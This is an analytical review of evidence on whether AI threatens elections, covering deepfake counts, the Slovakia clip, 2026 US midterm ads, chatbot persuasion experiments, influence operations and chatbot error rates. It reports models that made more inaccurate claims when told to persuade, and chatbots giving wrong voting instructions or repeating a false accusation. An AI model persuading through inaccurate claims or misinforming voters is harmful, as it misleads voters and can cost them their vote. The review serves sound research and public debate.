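Nielsen, Simon and Altay all think that mass persuasion is hard and that politicians' own dishonesty gets too little attention. Nielsen argues mainly about who misleads the public, while Simon and Altay focus on AI and argue against each fear separately, which makes their case easier to test. Unlike Nielsen, they also call the fears a moral panic.

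Simon and Altay disagree more seriously with Nielsen about elite cues, which he treats as an exception to the rule that persuasion fails. They cite research suggesting that the exception is narrow. People stop following their party when its position conflicts too strongly with their own interests, and even when given a cue, they respond to evidence and to the content of a policy. One study they cite supports Nielsen, at least for a politician's own side. It found that repeated exposure to Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

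If politicians also struggle to change minds, their lies may not matter more than AI does. Simon and Altay avoid much of this difficulty by pointing to what politicians do as well as what they say. Restricting who can vote, intimidating election officials and silencing journalists all damage democracy without persuading anybody. This argument is stronger than Nielsen's, but it supports a different conclusion, that politicians threaten democracy more than AI does. It does not show that politicians' falsehoods mislead more people than deepfakes do.

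### Counting the fakes of 2024

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections that the magazine WIRED had collected worldwide. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they report no deceptive intent in 39 of them. Of 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve the campaign's material, for instance by translating a speech. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams and 35 were political.

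Kapoor and Narayanan classed chatbots' wrong answers to voters as "not deceptive", so uses in that category were not necessarily harmless. They also corrected their essay's original claim that most of the uses were not deceptive.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar to each deceptive case without AI, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a voice impersonator could have recorded the same message. That is true, but an impersonator can refuse the job or talk to a reporter afterwards. Even a few hundred dollars, which is very little for a campaign, may also deter a teenager.

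Other counts from the same period, which Simon and Altay bring together, are also low.

| Place | What researchers counted | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Britain | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 cases |
| European Parliament and French elections | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 11 cases in total |
| Bangladesh | Items checked by fact-checkers | 1.9% |
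| United States | Misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| Worldwide | 1,695 checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

The British and European figures come from the Alan Turing Institute, which found no evidence that AI fakes had meaningfully affected the results. It did find that people had used AI to stir up hatred against political figures and confuse voters, which is harmful even if it changes no votes.

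These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed. They also capture pictures and recordings more reliably than writing, since a false post written by a chatbot looks like any other false post. Shares of fact-checks depend on what fact-checkers choose to examine. A fake seen by millions counts the same as one seen by fifty people. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their database may have many gaps. A German Marshall Fund list started in September 2023 has 133 entries.

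No one has counted how many votes AI changed. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have left traces such as gaps between polls and results. This argument is reasonable for a landslide but not for a close race. If one voter in 200 switches sides, the gap between two candidates moves by one percentage point, which can decide an election but is too small for most polls to detect.

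### The dispute over Slovakia

Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio clip appeared in which the pro-European candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a well-known journalist. Both quickly denied that it was real. The clip spread during the legal "silence period", when Slovak media may not discuss election developments. Šimečka was apparently ahead in the exit polls but lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine. The gap between the exit polls and the result did not settle whether the clip had changed the outcome, though some commentators called the election the first to be swung by deepfakes.

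In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) think that explanation is too simple. Fico's supporters tend to distrust pollsters, so the exit polls probably understated his vote. His message also had a large audience before anyone made the clip. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, more than half believed disinformation about election manipulation, and almost four in five saw Russia as their traditional Slavic brother.

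These conditions explain how Fico could win, but not whether the clip helped him or by how much. A fake about electoral fraud might even have been more effective in a country where so many people already suspected fraud. Neither side of the dispute has an estimate of how many votes the clip changed.

Simon and Altay quote this commentary to support their case, but De Nadal and Jančárik also criticise the 2023 paper. They doubt that low average consumption of misinformation makes deepfakes unimportant, because a small group can have great political influence. They also note that most of the studies come from a few countries that may not resemble Slovakia. The clip, the best-known election deepfake of 2023, apparently circulated widely on pro-Fico channels on Telegram, where researchers can see little. Fico kept silent about it, but other prominent politicians shared it, so it reached at least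 part of its audience through the kind of people Nielsen worries about.

### The American midterms of 2026

The low counts from 2024 reflect the tools and habits of that year. R Street Institute's *AI and elections*, written before the 2026 midterms, accepted that the effects had been far smaller than people feared but warned that better tools could change that. Campaigns had already become bolder in 2025. Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how John Reid, a Republican candidate in Virginia, debated an AI version of Ghazala Hashmi, his opponent and the eventual winner, after she turned down his invitations. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's campaign posted a deepfake advertisement against Zohran Mamdani and soon deleted it.

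Campaigns and their allies spent heavily on AI in 2026. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project said its figure was almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. The total includes honest AI ads and is less than 1% of the more than $15 billion spent on the whole 2024 cycle. But the spending weakens the argument from demand, because these advertisers paid to reach their audience.

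Some of the ads show opponents saying things they never said. The Express Tribune reported that the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, made a video in which the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff appears to say that he has only seen a farm on Instagram. When the story appeared, the Democrats' national committees had not joined their Republican counterparts in making such ads for the Senate races. Nielsen's advice to watch how politicians use technology applies to this campaign.

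Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI did not help propagandists with their main problem, distribution. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian attempt to get round that problem. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their copy. They tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of the stories. Langmoen examined one of the invented reporters in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*.

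This partly confirms the sceptics' view, since the operatives evidently thought they needed other people's audiences. It also counts against Simon and Altay's view that AI can hardly make a source look more trustworthy, because the invented reporters convinced editors, and readers then saw the stories under a real publication's name. But a published story may have few readers, and the Iranian articles pushed general anti-American themes, so they are not evidence that anyone altered the midterms.

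The same report covers a Russian operation in Latin America that depended less on AI. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russians set up a fake research centre and recruited local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The staff seem to have written much of what the centre published, while the operators used ChatGPT for tasks such as forging leaked documents. About six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described another operation that imitated an expert institution, in which a group of accounts promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

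Campaigns also began trying to influence chatbots' answers to voters, a tactic Simon and Altay do not consider in their discussion of chatbots. Xinhua describes a left-wing group's service that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. It also describes similar research on the right. A foundation of American political consultants found in a survey that one voter in five planned to use AI to research a race, though only 1% considered it their most credible source.

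In September, Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts were concerned voters would start to disbelieve real footage, a worry that persisted alongside worries about deception. Counting fakes cannot detect this effect, because the footage is genuine.

Early assessments after the vote were calm. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, noted that the Democrat James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, had won his Senate race in Texas. The deepfakes did not stop him from winning, but he might have won by more without them. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, were more reserved and said that fundamental questions remained about how reliable and effective the technology is. They were writing two weeks after the election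 about a meeting of researchers held just before it. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning to use AI in their ads and had much left to try.

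## Experiments on AI persuasion and tests of chatbots

Counts of election deepfakes miss a ten-minute argument between a voter and a chatbot, because it leaves no video for a fact-checker to find. Experiments can measure the effect of such arguments. Two large sets of experiments, published together in December 2025, one in Science and one in Nature, are the strongest evidence against the sceptics.

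### The December 2025 experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in which 19 language models argued with British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue one side, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. They collected 76,977 responses in total.

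The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A typical version moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

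Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, which supports Simon and Altay's doubts about tailored messages. Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. The more persuasive set-ups also produced more inaccurate claims. The researchers rated 81% of all claims accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to give information. In the most persuasive set-ups, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

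The errors seem to be a by-product of the persuasion, not its cause. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that David Rand, a senior author of both December papers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

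Two months before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, for the Nature paper. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by only 1.51 points. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their 2025 elections, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) notes that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

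The 3.9-point shift was measured on an attitude scale and isn't the percentage of voters who changed sides. According to Rand, quoted in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a change in voting intention. The American effect may have been smaller because almost everyone already had an opinion of Trump. When the same team tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. If familiarity is the reason, voters are hardest to sway in a presidential race and easier to sway in local contests and referendums.

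These results weaken the premise that mass persuasion mostly fails, at least when people actually have the conversations. They also challenge Nielsen's argument about trust. He expects an anonymous source to persuade few people because it has no standing with them. The chatbots had no such standing either, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but its arguments were apparently enough. Elite cues could still be stronger, since neither December study compared a chatbot with a politician addressing their own supporters.

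### What later experiments added

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, some of the same researchers compared AI with skilled human persuaders, running 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had three weeks' notice. It moved opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate test with real money, AI also raised more for Save the Children than canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years.

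The AI's advantage came largely from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers held it to the length and speed of human messages, that fell to about 12 and its lead over debaters they had coached disappeared. Participants could barely tell when claims were wrong, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied. That is less reassuring than Pfänder and Altay's finding that people can tell true headlines from false ones. A reader can stop and consider the single claim in a headline, but has little time to doubt each of 37 claims made in a quarter of an hour.

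But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore gain more from talking to voters in the last week than in the spring.

Opinions are also different from actions. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), British adults talked with an AI about one of eight real petitions, and could then sign with their name and email address. The conversation made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. The versions of the AI that changed the most minds were not the ones that gathered the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who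 already sympathised with the cause. This matters for elections because a campaign can win by getting its own supporters to vote, and studies that measure only changes in opinion would miss that effect. But voting usually takes more effort than signing a petition at the end of a paid survey.

Other experiments support the sceptics. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with videos of human advocates and real campaign advertisements in two experiments with 10,417 people. The chatbots were about as persuasive, and in the first experiment the two effects were still similar five weeks later. This direct comparison is fairer than the one behind the claim of a fourfold effect, which compared a new experiment with advertisements from earlier elections. However, Chen and colleagues used older models and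 tested policy issues, not candidates. Another study, described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), found that interactive chats changed attitudes no more than a single generic message. The *Science* experiments found conversation much more persuasive than a good written argument, but that advantage does not appear in every study.

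However, Chen and colleagues also found that their chatbots were equally persuasive whether they claimed to be human or identified themselves as AI, which counts against Nielsen's scepticism.

### From paid participants to voters

None of these experiments took place inside a campaign. Vargiu and Nai point out that the researchers paid people to sit through a political conversation that most voters would leave, and that participants heard only one side, whereas in an election the other side responds. Waldron reports that Rand himself calls getting people to engage with a chatbot "a high bar to clear".

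Chen and colleagues treat persuasion as two steps: a voter must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Laboratory studies skip the first step. Including the cost of finding an audience, Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. They still doubted that chatbots were a substantial threat in 2025, because campaigns had no way to buy more conversations as easily as they could buy more advertising.

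*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* generalises the argument. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but hardly any message is tens of times as persuasive as average. This is close to Nielsen's reasoning about volume and influence, which the experiments do not refute.

### A worked illustration

These invented figures show how reach and effect combine. Suppose 3 million people vote, and 1% of them talk to a chatbot that supports candidate A. If the conversation raises A's share of the vote among those 30,000 people by 5 percentage points, all at candidate B's expense, 1,500 people switch from B to A. A's share of the total vote rises by 0.05 points (1% of 5). Each switch adds a vote to A and takes one from B, so A gains twice as much on B, 0.1 points or 3,000 votes.

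| Voters reached | Effect left on election day | Opposing campaign | Change in A's share | Change in A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | all 5 points | none | 0.05 points | 3,000 votes |
| 1% | one third | none | 0.02 points | 1,000 votes |
| 10% | all 5 points | none | 0.50 points | 30,000 votes |
| 10% | one third | none | 0.17 points | 10,000 votes |
| 10% | one third | cancels half | 0.08 points | 5,000 votes |

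In the first row, the chatbot reverses the result only if B would otherwise have won by fewer than 3,000 votes out of 3 million, and margins that small are rare. Reaching ten times as many voters could close a one-point gap, but only if the whole effect lasts until election day. If two thirds of it fades first, the chatbot must reach 30% of voters to close the same gap. An opposing chatbot with equal reach and skill would cancel the effect.

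If Chen and colleagues' cost estimate for changing policy opinions also held for votes, switching the 1,500 votes in the first row would cost between $72,000 and $111,000. Many campaigns could afford that, but they would find it harder to recruit 30,000 voters in one constituency who are willing to talk politics with a chatbot.

Coordinated AI agents might ease that problem by joining existing conversations. A warning about such agents on social media, published in Science in January 2026, was a forecast, and researchers have so far observed only more limited uses of AI. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their study of expert persuaders, cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, and research finding that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. Neither is evidence that coordinated agents have changed an election.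 The same researchers point out that platforms can require accounts to verify who they are, which would limit the agents' reach. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a paper from May 2026, predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will still be difficult to achieve at scale, but that AI will help actors who previously lacked the means to produce propaganda.

### Voters who go to the chatbot themselves

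The problem of reach looks different when people choose to open a chatbot. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 American adults that the polling centre AP-NORC conducted in late September 2026. Before the midterms, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

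Labow describes these users as few. They are a minority, but a tenth of adults matches the reach in the lower rows of the table, and no campaign had to pay for it. Their chatbots did not all favour the same candidate, so any effects on them would partly cancel out. The effects would stop cancelling out if a popular model leaned one way, by accident or because its maker wanted it to. Studies that track visits to unreliable websites would not detect such a lean.

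McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

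In a second test, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, put election questions to eight models and got a higher figure, with at least one factual error in almost 40% of the answers, according to an AFP report in Tjekdet's *Kunstig intelligens skaber nye problemer ved det amerikanske valg* (2026). Claude confused Don Davis, a Democratic congressman from North Carolina, with someone else and said he had run a school district. Google's Gemini put Pennsylvania's deadline for requesting a postal ballot a week too late. Google replied that it has strict quality requirements for election topics, and Anthropic did not answer AFP's request for comment.

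The two percentages measure different things. Forum AI's figure counts a long answer as an error if it gets one detail of a candidate's biography wrong, though that may do no harm. The Pennsylvania mistake could cause someone to lose their vote, and Forum AI found that the models did worse on practical questions about voting than on questions about candidates.

Twelve percent of adults turn to AI for voting instructions. At an error rate of 14%, between one and two adults in a hundred might receive a wrong answer. The real number is uncertain, since some people ask several questions and others check what they are told. Wrong voting instructions are also a different kind of harm from the one Nielsen discusses. They can cause a voter to miss a deadline without changing the voter's mind, so research on how hard people are to persuade is no reason to discount this harm.

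The test Nielsen ran with Simon and Fletcher on the 2024 British election is now mainly of historical interest because chatbots have changed so much since then.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. Jessica Brandt recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that the next morning Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard asked about it. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention it. In September both companies had announced safeguards for the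 midterms, and neither responded to NewsGuard's requests for comment.

Brandt attributes the failure to a "data void", a period when a false claim is online but no reliable source has yet addressed it. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from this without planning to. She also claims that the chatbots helped the falsehood reach a much broader audience than any social media post could, but the evidence does not establish this. The 850,000 views are on record, but nobody has published how many voters asked a chatbot about Talarico that morning, and the chatbots could mislead only those who asked.

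Even so, like the Iranian operation's invented reporters, the case weakens Simon and Altay's premise that AI can hardly make a source look more trustworthy, because chatbots presented an unknown account's accusation as an answer from Google or Microsoft. It does not weaken the premise that such falsehoods rarely decide elections, since it provides no evidence that the video or the chatbots' answers changed any votes.

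Nielsen's concern about politicians applies to chatbots too. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that the president and his administration "repeat a lot of the falsehoods about our elections" and had also cut back federal work on spreading accurate information. A chatbot that relies on official sources gives little protection when officials mislead the public, and fewer reliable sources mean more data voids.

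### AI that corrects falsehoods

The same ability to marshal facts can also counter misinformation. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, describes an experiment with 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 election. Some read a short AI-written article that warned them about a false rumour and explained the facts, a technique known as "pre-bunking". They then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour, which the researchers adapted from the right-wing site Breitbart. Their confidence in the rumour fell slightly, while it rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people who had first read an article on an unrelated subject. The benefit was smaller but still present a week later.

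That rise of 0.43 points, though small, came from a single article, whereas a single mock news story had no significant effect on beliefs in the earlier experiments.

Once human experts had refined the AI's instructions, its articles worked as well without further human review as with it. This removes a serious limit on pre-bunking, because nobody can write a separate article by hand for every new rumour. But the researchers gave people the articles to read, and the voters who most need a correction might never open one. They also chose familiar rumours, such as hacked voting machines, for which reliable facts already existed, whereas an AI would have had hardly any to use on the morning after the Talarico video.
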